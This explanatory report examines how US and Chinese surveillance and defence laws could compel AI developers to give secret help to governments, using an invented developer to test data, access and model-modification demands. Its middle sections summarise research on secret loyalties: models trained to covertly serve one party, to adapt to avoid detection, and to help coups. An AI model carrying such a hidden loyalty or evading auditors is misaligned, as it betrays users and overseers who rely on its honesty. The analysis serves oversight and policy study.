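# Legal powers that let states compel secret help from AI developers

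## What a government can ask of an AI developer

Several states have laws that let officials order a private company to help with national security work, and some of those laws forbid the company from telling anyone. The older laws were written when those companies were banks, factories and telephone networks. Officials can now try to apply them to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

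Compelled assistance is help that a company must give a government under threat of legal penalty. A gag rule is a legal ban on disclosing an order or its contents, and it can come from a statute, the order itself or the classification of the material. Together, they raise a concern about government-directed misuse, meaning harmful or unlawful use of an AI model by a state or on its orders. If a state can force a developer to help and forbid it to say so, the public might never learn what the model did.

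Discussion focuses mainly on four legal instruments. The FBI can use a national security letter (NSL) to demand limited customer records without a judge's approval, usually with a gag order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs foreign intelligence surveillance in the United States and can be used to obtain both the content of communications and records about them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the US president direct private industry for national defense. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep secret what they learn about it.

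### How AI companies look for misuse

AI companies already screen users to catch people who abuse their models, by checking who their customers are and what they do with the models. For some customers, this screening starts with proof of identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks certain users for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, for instance when they try to use particular capabilities.

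Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who sends input to its products, and several of its prohibitions seem aimed at governments. Users may not track people without their consent, run facial recognition or predictive policing, or pick out content to censor for a government body. However, the policy allows Anthropic to sign contracts with some government customers that adjust these limits to the customer's mission and legal authority, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

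Enforcement is mostly automatic at first. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans content and behaviour for signs of a violation. It uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal material. When the software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If the reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

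Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These totals are a poor measure of serious abuse because the company also bans people for being under 18 or for signing up from an unsupported country.

Screening does catch some government users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company banned 16 accounts tied to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies, and a cluster of accounts linked to Chinese municipal police and state security bodies. It also banned a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who was using Claude to build a phone surveillance platform, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards, for Mali's intelligence service. In each case the company published what it had found. But these users had come to Anthropic as ordinary customers, and an Iranian security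 unit has no legal means of ordering a Californian company to keep its account open.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the team's work as detecting, investigating and attributing abuse, then disrupting it, strengthening safeguards and sharing findings. This work assumes that the company is free to refuse to serve an abuser and to report them. Even if detection worked perfectly, an order to keep serving a customer would stop the company from disrupting the abuse, and a gag rule would stop it from sharing its findings.

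*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that the relevant US federal statute permits companies to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but does not require them to. A Canadian case shows how much the decision whether to report can matter. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and human reviewers banned it. They did not tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company would refer the account under its revised criteria, and that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

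Reports of this kind usually go to the police or a security agency. That makes sense when the abuser is a private individual, but less so when the abuser works for the agency that would receive the report.

### Three demands on one developer

An invented developer, Larkfield, illustrates what changes when the government holds legal power over the company. Larkfield runs a chat assistant for the public, sells the same model to businesses, monitors both for misuse and publishes its findings twice a year. An agency of its home government makes three demands, one after another.

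**The data demand** is an order to hand over information the company holds, in this case six months of one user's conversations. Real developers routinely handle requests like this. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content, such as prompts and replies, and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received 224 requests for names, payment details and other account information, and disclosed data in response to 146. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows increases in the first half of 2026, to 146 content requests and 620 non-content requests. Anthropic reported two content requests and 20 requests for other account data in the second half of 2025.

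These figures exclude NSLs and FISA requests, which US companies report separately and only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so an outsider cannot tell whether it received none or more than two hundred.

Very few people at Larkfield would have to know about the data demand. A lawyer checks the order, and someone with database access exports the file. The researchers who train the model would not have to know, and perhaps neither would the chief executive. The data could be used to surveil the user. People tell chat assistants about their health, their politics and their plans, and a journalist's conversations might identify a source. The agency has taken records without making Larkfield's model do anything new, so strictly speaking this is not yet misuse of a model.

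**The access demand** is an order to let the government use a model on terms the company does not offer to others. The agency wants Larkfield to run its model without usage limits or monitoring.

Governments already get special terms by agreement, and these agreements give a good idea of what an order could take away. Anthropic has written exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies can use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the safeguards on its classified work for the US defence department. The models stay in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems and can update its classifiers, and company engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff. OpenAI wrote that this arrangement lets it verify independently that the department respects its limits, including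 a ban on mass domestic surveillance. Under Larkfield's access demand, the company would supply the computing but see nothing of how it was used. Companies can also agree to see less. The national security principles that OpenAI published in July 2026 allow for highly sensitive settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited."

More people would have to know this time, perhaps a dozen. Lawyers and at least one senior executive would have to approve the service, engineers would have to build it, and someone on the safeguards team would have to exempt it from monitoring so that colleagues didn't ask why a very heavy user left no logs. If the agency instead ran a copy of the model on its own machines, most of these people could stop working on it after the handover, and Larkfield couldn't see how the agency used it.

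The most obvious harm is surveillance on a scale that used to be impractical. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a congressional subcommittee that many of people's protections had depended on how much work it took to follow someone. A language model removes much of that work. In his example, it could infer that a person belongs to a particular mosque from their website visits, social media activity and phone location during services.

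**The modification demand** is an order to change a model, by removing its refusals or training in new behaviour. It comes in two versions.

In the milder version, Larkfield must make the agency a private copy of its model that no longer refuses requests. Such a copy would do tasks that existing models sometimes refuse. Claude turned down the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, although Anthropic found that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Custom models for governments already exist. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief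 executive wrote that his company was the first to provide them to national security customers. A custom model may still refuse requests, though, and OpenAI's February statement ruled out supplying "guardrails off" models to the Department of War.

In the more serious version, Larkfield must retrain the model it sells to everyone so that it secretly favours the government. The model would then have a secret loyalty, meaning it has been trained to serve one party's interests while appearing normal. It might slant its answers about an election, or leave weaknesses in code it writes for opposition groups. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes crude secret loyalties, which need a trigger or produce a simple bias, from sophisticated ones, in which the model plans across many situations for the party it secretly serves and adapts to avoid detection. It rates the sophisticated kind as the most severe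 long-term threat, and judged that models at the time could not yet scheme in this way but might soon be able to. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one of three risk factors for a seizure of power, and names heads of state and military officials among the likeliest plotters.

Modifying a model takes training data, computing time, a training run and tests of the result. A small team could do this for a private copy. To modify the public model, Larkfield would also have to brief or deceive the people who evaluate each release, and outside testers might still notice the change. Having to keep so many people quiet offers some protection against secret changes. That protection would be weaker at a developer where AI systems did most of the training and testing and answered to a few executives.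 Forethought's first risk factor is a related one, an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders.

### Compulsion, secrecy and misuse

Debates about such demands tend to conflate whether the developer must help, whether it must keep silent, and whether the government uses the help lawfully. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Anthropic spoke openly about a government order it had to obey in June 2026. It disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 12 after an export control directive that cited "national security authorities", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that agencies had told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from the two models, and that the company said it could comply at short notice only by cutting off everyone. Some threats of compulsion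 are also public. TechRadar and many other outlets reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force Anthropic to give the military full access to its models.

OpenAI's defence agreement is closer to the reverse of compelled, secret help. The company signed voluntarily and chose which clauses to publish, and The Intercept (2026) described how its executives and researchers gave their account in a series of posts on X. But the work takes place on classified systems, and outsiders have little means of checking how the agreement operates.

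Lawfulness is harder to define, because a use can be legal and still do the damage that a company's rules exist to prevent. The American Civil Liberties Union made this point in a brief supporting Anthropic in a lawsuit against the government. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) quotes its argument that agencies "lawfully" collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it, because privacy law lags decades behind the technology. If the agency in Larkfield's access demand fed purchased location data into the model and asked for profiles of protest organisers, every step might be legal.

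A lawful order can also be used unlawfully. A judge might properly approve the data demand in a spying case, and an official might later pass the conversations to a politician's office. Larkfield could not distinguish this order from one that would be used lawfully, because the agency can name an account without explaining what it will do with the contents.

There are good, ordinary reasons for secrecy. If one of Larkfield's users is planning a bombing and learns that investigators have asked for his conversations, he can destroy evidence, warn his accomplices or attack sooner. Anthropic's policy is to tell users about government requests for their data unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency, so without a gag rule he would probably find out. In counter-intelligence work, disclosing an order shows a foreign service which of its accounts investigators have found. Secrecy also protects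 people whom investigators look into and clear. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) accepts that security decisions "may necessarily involve secrecy", and argues that elected officials and public oversight bodies, rather than AI companies, should police the government.

Guariglia objects that secrecy also keeps the public and lawmakers from knowing when AI models make mistakes, and OpenAI's answer does depend on overseers who can see what is going on. The weight each side deserves seems to vary with the demand. The argument that secrecy protects investigations fits the data demand best, because that demand concerns a particular suspect and the need for secrecy mostly ends with the case. It fits the access demand less well. An agency has reason to hide its targets, and may not want adversaries to know what it can do, but revealing that it uses a model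 without limits would not alert any particular target. The argument hardly applies to a secret loyalty in a public model, where secrecy protects the modification itself, since users who knew about it would stop trusting the model.

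## Three views on whether secret compulsion hides misuse

People who work on surveillance law and on AI disagree about whether secret orders would hide government-directed misuse. Critics think that when a company is forbidden to disclose an order, its safeguards can't detect misuse by its own government. Defenders answer that the powers are narrow and that judges and legislators supervise them. Other writers doubt that orders matter much, since a state can get help from AI developers through contracts or threats. Few of these people have written about surveillance law and frontier models together, so making any of the three cases means combining work written for other purposes.

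### Safeguards blind to their own government

The critics' case rests on two lines of work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out one of them in *AI-enabled coups*, which Forethought published in 2025. The other comes from groups that have long fought secret surveillance law, chiefly the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school. Together they give an argument with five premises:

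1. A government can legally order a developer to hand over data, provide special access to a model, or change a model.
2. It can forbid everyone at the company who knows about the order to disclose it.
3. An order with a gag rule disables a company's safeguards where the user is the government, because the company can neither refuse the user nor publish what it finds.
4. The courts, legislators and auditors who might check the government depend on it for their information.
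5. As AI systems take over the work of building and running models, a secret order requires the cooperation of fewer people who might refuse or leak.

If all five premises hold, a government could misuse a frontier model for years before the public found out. The third premise follows from how screening works, but the other four need more support.

For the first premise, critics point to a change Congress made to FISA in 2024. Under Section 702 of the act, the government can send a company a directive, a written order to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Only an "electronic communication service provider" can receive one. In 2023 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears FISA cases in secret, ruled that the term did not cover one type of company, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing. The Biden administration then asked Congress to widen the definition.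 Goitein (2026) explained in *Review and Reform*, the Brennan Center's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the drafters deliberately used vague language to conceal the type of company, which was classified. House members had three days to study the text.

The new definition covers almost any business that provides a service and has access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein's examples include grocery stores, barber shops and office landlords. Larkfield stores its users' conversations, so it would presumably be covered. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, admitted that the provision "could have been drafted better" but still urged his colleagues to pass it. The administration promised to use the provision only for the type of company in the court case, but that promise does not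 bind later administrations.

Goitein also worries about how a smaller business would comply. A large email provider can pick out one target's messages and hand them over. A business that can't do this might have to give National Security Agency (NSA) staff direct access to its equipment and trust them to keep only the messages of legitimate foreign targets. This is still surveillance of communications rather than use of a model, but it falls partway between a demand for data and a demand for access.

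The civil-liberties groups have the most experience with the fourth premise, about overseers. Guariglia told Congress that EFF has spent decades trying to expose secret government interpretations of national security statutes. He expects AI to make the problem worse by combining two kinds of secrecy. Developers already keep their training data and methods as commercial secrets. If an agency then classifies what it does with a model, independent auditors and people who sue the government can see neither how the model was made nor how it is used. Goitein adds that the surveillance court still hears only from the government in too many cases.

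Her testimony also lists what officials did under these conditions. In March 2022 the government told the court about more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of data collected under FISA. In other incidents, agents searched for the communications of 19,000 donors to a political campaign and of people who had protested against the police killing of George Floyd. From 2018 to 2024 the FBI needed a court order before it could read the results of certain searches in criminal investigations. The requirement applied at least 100 times, and the FBI never got an order. These numbers are alarming, but the public knows them because overseers eventually found the violations and the government released the findings.

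The fifth premise comes from Forethought. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of those people refuse orders or talk to journalists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI removes this check. Once a few people had planted a secret loyalty in one model, that model could help train the same loyalty into its successors. They think a company executive is the most likely culprit, but they also consider government officials, and find the danger especially plausible if state control of AI development grows until some officials effectively run the project. In one of their scenarios, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a single agency, then uses his exclusive access to win elections, watch the population and pursue opponents in court.

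Legal orders would weaken several of the protections that Forethought recommends. Forethought is optimistic partly because a government can't unilaterally rewrite the terms of service for AI systems it buys, but a valid access demand would let it do more or less that. Forethought also wants developers to tell employees, legislators from every major party and independent auditors how powerful models are being used, and a gag rule could make much of this illegal. It expects that a developer might also deny auditors the access to training data and model internals they would need to find a secret loyalty, on grounds that include national security.

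This part of the argument is a forecast. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its risk factors depended on AI much more capable than existing systems, and that it would have been very difficult at that time to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. The premise becomes more plausible as developers hand more of their work to AI. But the first premise has to be true already, and defenders of the powers dispute it.

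### Narrow powers with several supervisors

National security letters reach the least information of the American powers, although they sound the most dangerous because the FBI can issue one without a judge. The Justice Department's 2008 opinion *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* concluded that a letter to a communications provider can obtain only a customer's name, address, length of service and toll billing records. The FBI can't ask in advance whether the provider serves a particular person. On this reading, a letter might require Larkfield to identify the user in the data demand, but it would not get the agency six months of conversations.

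Section 702 covers the content of communications, but the target must be a foreigner abroad and the purpose must be foreign intelligence. Klein, who directs the Strauss Center, a security and law institute at the University of Texas, testified at the same Senate hearing as Goitein. His testimony, *Review and Reform* (2026), defended Section 702 as a safe and very cheap way to gather intelligence at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible. The Strauss Center's *Klein Testifies to Senate Judiciary Committee on FISA Reauthorization and Reform* (2026) quotes him on the basic principle that the government collects its foreign targets' data when the data passes through the United States. Retraining a model would be a very different kind of help from supplying data in this way.

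Defenders also read the 2024 definition more narrowly than Goitein does. Garland (2024), then attorney general, called it a "technical amendment" that was "narrowly tailored" to a gap the surveillance court had identified and to 15 years of change in internet technology.

*How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026), a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes supervision by all three branches of government. Justice Department lawyers must review every decision to target someone under Section 702 and, within 180 days, every FBI search for an American's communications. The surveillance court must appoint outside advisers when it reviews the government's applications to run the programme, and it can hold officials in contempt. Officials must review the court's significant opinions for public release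 within 180 days, and the FBI sends Congress figures on its searches every quarter.

Companies can also challenge a directive before the surveillance court, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The 2023 ruling on the definition of a provider came from such a challenge. The company won, and the government had to go to Congress for a broader law. Critics cite the episode to show how broad the definition has become, but it is also some of the better evidence that a secret court can rule against the government.

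Congress can also refuse such powers, as it did when Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after lawmakers failed to agree on a renewal. Existing directives stay in force until they expire, and the court can still make a company obey them. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that collection could continue until March 17, 2027. In late November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress, while Senator Ron Wyden and his allies were holding out for major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. Without a renewal, the government will generally have to seek an order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

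Defenders can add that large secret programmes tend to leak. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised a set of surveillance programmes, code-named Stellar Wind, without asking Congress. The New York Times exposed the warrantless collection of Americans' international communications in December 2005, though by then it had run for about four years. The government then sought the surveillance court's approval, met resistance and had to ask Congress to change the law.

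Some details make supervision look weaker. Goitein reported that in 2024 FBI agents used at least one search tool that did not log each use, so nobody knows how many improper searches they made with it. The Intercept (2026) noted that no one from the administration came to the January hearing to answer senators' questions. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that in April Wyden reached an agreement with the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee that was supposed to guarantee the release of a secret court opinion within 15 days. Almost eight weeks later, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the government had published the opinion. The Service also reported that two senior Republican senators had asked for a draft executive order, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap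 left by Section 702.

A larger problem is that most of these checks belong to Section 702 and apply to the data demand when the user is a foreigner abroad. For an access or modification demand under some other law, defenders must rely mainly on the claim that no statute allows such a demand.

### Help without an order

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of a model. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, the government had made a request and the commerce secretary had followed it with a warning call, but there was no formal order. People who think legal compulsion matters little see this as how states normally deal with AI developers.

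The review of new models before release works in a similar way. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes an executive order of June 2 that set up a voluntary 30-day process for very capable models, with benchmarks that will be classified and may never be published. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks. Michelle De Mooy argued in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process had operated with no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that the labs had probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret.

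After Anthropic recently refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, the government designated it a supply chain risk, which effectively barred agencies and contractors from doing business with it. EFF estimated that the sanctions could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. EFF called the sanctions retaliation and a clear signal that other companies must do what the government wants or face the same treatment.

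An agency may need neither pressure nor an order for some kinds of misuse. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, and the American Civil Liberties Union both point out that agencies can legally analyse purchased data in bulk. Goitein notes that if Congress tightened one surveillance law, agencies could use a more permissive one or go to a data broker.

A state could also do without the companies' help by running a model released for download or building its own. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of the development of human-level AI, but took no position on how likely it is. In that scenario, officials would run the development themselves and would not need to compel a company.

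These writers are probably right that pressure is more common than compulsion, at least in the cases that have become public. But a company can usually talk about a threat, unlike an order that bars disclosure. Anthropic answered the Pentagon in public, and the dispute was in the news for months. A government planning something the public would hate therefore has good reason to prefer a secret order, unless it can find a willing firm and classify the contract.

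Pressure also works better when there is law behind it, because a company may comply with a polite request mainly out of concern about the order that could follow. The commerce secretary's call to OpenAI came two weeks after the government had used export controls against Anthropic. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) observed that the government had shown it was willing to use extraordinary powers on AI developers, only days after an executive order declaring that it would not force them to comply. Neil Chilson, a former White House AI adviser, complained of a "Sword of Damocles over every lab's head".

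### The questions that divide them

The three views overlap. EFF and Goitein give reasons to fear secret law and reasons to think the government can avoid needing it. Most of the disagreement is over five questions.

**Can the law demand work on a model, or only data?** If it can demand only data, the critics' first premise fails for two of the three demands on Larkfield, and the worst kinds of misuse would require a willing developer. The main American law that might go further is the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, it lets the president make companies accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and perhaps control who gets the computing power to train large models. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. China's intelligence law uses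 broader language, and scholars disagree about how much it compels.

**Does secrecy hold?** Anthropic announced the export control directive on the day it took effect. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. But the directive apparently came without a gag order, so it is weak evidence about whether gag orders work. The cloud company that fought its directive in 2023 is a better test, and there secrecy partly failed. Within about a year the press had reported what kind of business the company was, though the government still treats that fact as classified.

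There seems to be no public record of a government secretly ordering a developer to retrain a frontier model. Defenders of these powers can find this mildly reassuring, while critics can reply that a gag rule would produce the same lack of evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on how quickly such secrets usually come out. The Stellar Wind surveillance program took about four years to become public, and frontier models have not been valuable to intelligence agencies for much longer than that.

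Whether the government needs an order probably depends on what it demands. A data broker can sell an agency someone's location history, but not the conversations that Larkfield stores, so the agency still needs legal process or Larkfield's cooperation to get those. An agency can often get special access by contract. A secret loyalty in a public model is harder to get this way, because discovery could ruin the company that agreed to it. The government would need an order, a very serious threat or an executive who shared its aims.

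**Could outsiders notice?** When Larkfield hands over a user's conversations, the chat assistant works as before, so the user has nothing to examine. Outsiders also can't examine a private copy that runs on an agency's own machines. A change to the public model is easier to notice, since millions of people use it and independent researchers can test it for odd behaviour. It is much less certain that such testing would find a loyalty the government had taken trouble to hide, particularly if the testers can't inspect the training data.

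## What national security letters and FISA orders can demand

Congress wrote the American surveillance statutes to obtain people's communications and related records. The data demand on Larkfield fits that purpose fairly easily. The access and modification demands are harder to fit, and any argument that the statutes cover them depends on a few words about the "assistance" a company must provide.

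### National security letters

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2709. Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, only the FBI director, a designee at headquarters no lower than deputy assistant director, or the agent in charge of a field office can issue a national security letter (NSL). That official must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. Relevance is a much lower standard than the probable cause required for a warrant. If the investigation concerns an American, it can't rest solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. The letter must also name a specific person, entity, phone number or account, so the FBI couldn't use one to ask Larkfield to identify every user who had discussed a protest.

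Two subsections of the statute differ on which records the FBI can get. One requires providers to comply with requests for "electronic communication transactional records", which could include a good deal of internet activity. The next, on what the FBI may request, lists only a few basic records, and the Justice Department's 2008 opinion, *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, confined the bureau to those. The opinion read "toll billing records" a little broadly, to include any records that a company could use to charge for calls, whether or not it does. That reading adds little in Larkfield's case, because a chat assistant has no calls to bill for.

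The FBI never fully accepted the opinion. According to a news story reposted as mfpsnews' *The secret government requests for customer information Yahoo* (2016), the bureau said it interpreted the opinion differently, and its director, James Comey, told a congressional hearing that "we need it very much." The records at issue included browsing histories and email headers, but not the contents of emails. Under the FBI's interpretation, Larkfield might have to supply logs of when its user connected and from which internet addresses, but neither interpretation would let the FBI obtain the conversations.

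A company can ask a federal court to review a national security letter (NSL), and the letter must include notice of that right. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* explains that Congress wrote this right, which also covers the gag, into all five NSL statutes. Four of the five deal mainly with financial and credit records. According to the same report, the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's use of its expanded powers after 2001 and found that agents had broken the NSL statutes, the attorney general's guidelines and the bureau's own policies, though not the criminal law. Agents had also obtained records through "exigent letters" and other informal requests in place of NSLs, where the limits on what an NSL can demand offered little protection. The FBI later stopped this practice.

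An NSL could not support the access or modification demands, because section 2709 deals only with handing over records and has no clause on facilities or technical help.

### Traditional FISA orders

FISA's original procedure resembles a warrant application that a judge hears in secret. With the attorney general's approval, a federal officer applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the application must identify or describe the target, give sworn facts about them, state how long the surveillance will last and propose limits on what agencies keep about Americans. The judge hears only the government's side. To approve the order, the judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the account or place in question. The target can be an American living in the United States.

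The attorney general can approve up to a year of surveillance without a court order if it targets communications channels that only foreign powers use and there is no substantial likelihood of picking up Americans' communications. A chat assistant open to the public would be very unlikely to qualify.

When a judge approves surveillance under section 1805 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the government can also have the judge order a common carrier, landlord, custodian "or other specified person" to furnish "all information, facilities, or technical assistance" needed for the surveillance. Whoever receives the order must keep the surveillance secret and disturb the target's service as little as possible. Because the order can reach any "other specified person", Larkfield would be unlikely to avoid it by arguing that a chatbot is not a telephone network.

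The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes separate FISA procedures for physical searches, for devices that record who is contacting whom, and for certain business records. The agency might have to use one of these, rather than an order for live surveillance, to get six months of stored conversations. Either way, it has a plausible route to everything Larkfield's user typed if he is a suspected foreign agent, but it should not have one if he is a reporter with inconvenient sources. Larkfield could do little to check which he is, because it would learn of the order only after the judge had signed it and would have to take any objection back to the same court.

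### Section 702 directives

Under Section 702, officials choose surveillance targets without a judge approving each one. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a certification containing rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans and searching the results. If the court finds a fault, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop. If the court approves, officials can run the programme for up to a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, cites an estimate from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence of 349,823 targets in 2025.

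Officials may target only foreigners abroad, and may not target one as a pretext for watching someone inside the United States. Gathering foreign intelligence need only be a significant purpose of the collection. Foreign intelligence is a broad category that has long included information relating to the conduct of foreign affairs, and in 2024 Congress added the international drug trade. The government therefore does not have to suspect a target of wrongdoing. A trade official in Jakarta who uses Larkfield's assistant to draft negotiating papers could be a target.

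While a certification is in force, the two officials can send a company a written directive. The U.S. Code's *§ 1881a. Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* requires the company to immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". As with a traditional order, the company must keep the work secret and disrupt the target's service as little as possible.

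The terms are designed to make compliance easy. The government pays the company for its help and releases it from liability, which matters because federal law otherwise lets customers sue a provider that improperly discloses their communications. A company that objects can petition the surveillance court, appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The government can ask the surveillance court to order compliance, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it still refuses. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore have reason to prefer compliance to secret litigation and possible penalties.

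If Larkfield's user is a foreigner abroad, the agency can use a directive to get the data it demands. If she lives in Ohio, the government can't target her under Section 702, although it may keep messages of hers that it collects while targeting someone else. With a chat assistant, the other party to the conversation is a machine, so the agency would incidentally collect an American's words mostly when a foreign target pasted the American's emails into the chat and asked for a summary.

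### Whether an AI developer is a provider

The U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* lists the "electronic communication service providers" that must obey a directive. They include telecommunications carriers, electronic communication services, remote computing services and any other communication service with access to people's messages. In 2024 Congress added businesses with access to equipment that is used, or "may be used", to carry or store messages. The officers, employees, custodians and agents of these businesses count as providers too. Read literally, the definition would let the government address a directive to a single engineer at Larkfield, though no public case shows it doing so.

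The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* defines an electronic communication service as one that gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Almost any transfer of writing, images or data by wire is an electronic communication, so a prompt sent to Larkfield's servers is one. But Larkfield is the recipient of the prompt, whereas a telephone or email company carries messages between its customers and other people. If receiving what customers type were enough, nearly every website would be a communication service. Larkfield's argument that it isn't one would be weaker if it let several users share a conversation, or sold an AI agent that sent emails for them.

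Larkfield better fits the definition of a remote computing service, which the U.S. Code gives as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Larkfield's chat assistant processes what members of the public type and stores the conversations. Larkfield also processes data for businesses, whose software sends requests to the same model through an interface called an API. If any business can sign up for the API, Larkfield probably offers it "to the public". A model that Larkfield built for one customer might fall outside the definition.

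So Larkfield would probably have been a provider even before Congress widened the definition in 2024, at least for its chat assistant and its API. No public ruling seems to address whether any AI developer is a provider.

This classification may limit the use of NSLs, because Section 2709 covers wire and electronic communication services but does not mention remote computing. If Larkfield offers only remote computing, it could have to hand over a foreign user's conversations under Section 702 but have grounds to refuse an NSL for the user's name. OpenAI's published range for national security requests can't show how the FBI treats the question, because the range begins at zero.

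### The data-centre ruling and the 2024 amendment

The data-centre case provides the best public evidence of how judges read the definition. The surveillance court ruled for the company in 2022, and the Court of Review affirmed in 2023. The intelligence director's office announced both rulings in *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*, with the type of service blacked out. Emptywheel (2023), a national security blog, worked out from the redacted text that the company offered at least two services and seemed to dispute the directive for only one of them. Haska (2024), in a case summary for the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports the judges' finding that this service did not let users send or receive communications. The court modified the directive instead of cancelling it. The Court of Review added that Congress could update the law.

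The judges' method probably matters more to an AI developer than the outcome does. They classified each service separately and held that the classification depends on "the service being rendered", not on anything else about the company. Under that approach, Larkfield's chat assistant and its API are separate services, and training a model is not a service to any user. A directive for the assistant's messages would not automatically extend to the machines that train Larkfield's next model.

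The House intelligence committee first tried to overturn the ruling in December 2023 with a bill that never reached a vote. Its second attempt became law in April 2024, when the Senate passed it 60 to 34, according to Lawfare. The amendment also added "custodian" to the list of people the government can compel to help, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024).

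The amendment exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. ZwillGen thought the drafters' need to exempt coffee shops and senior centres showed how broad the rule was. The firm thought the rule could still reach delivery staff, cleaning contractors and utility companies. It compared the amended rule to the Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary law whose broad assistance provision Congress had rejected when it wrote Section 702.

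For Larkfield, the amendment mainly removes any doubt about remote computing. If Larkfield rents the servers that store its users' conversations, the cloud company also qualifies, and the agency might be able to get the conversations from that company without Larkfield knowing. The amendment may also weaken the argument that training is out of reach. The older categories depend on the service a company offers, but the new one depends partly on the equipment it can access, and the same computing cluster can both train models and serve users.

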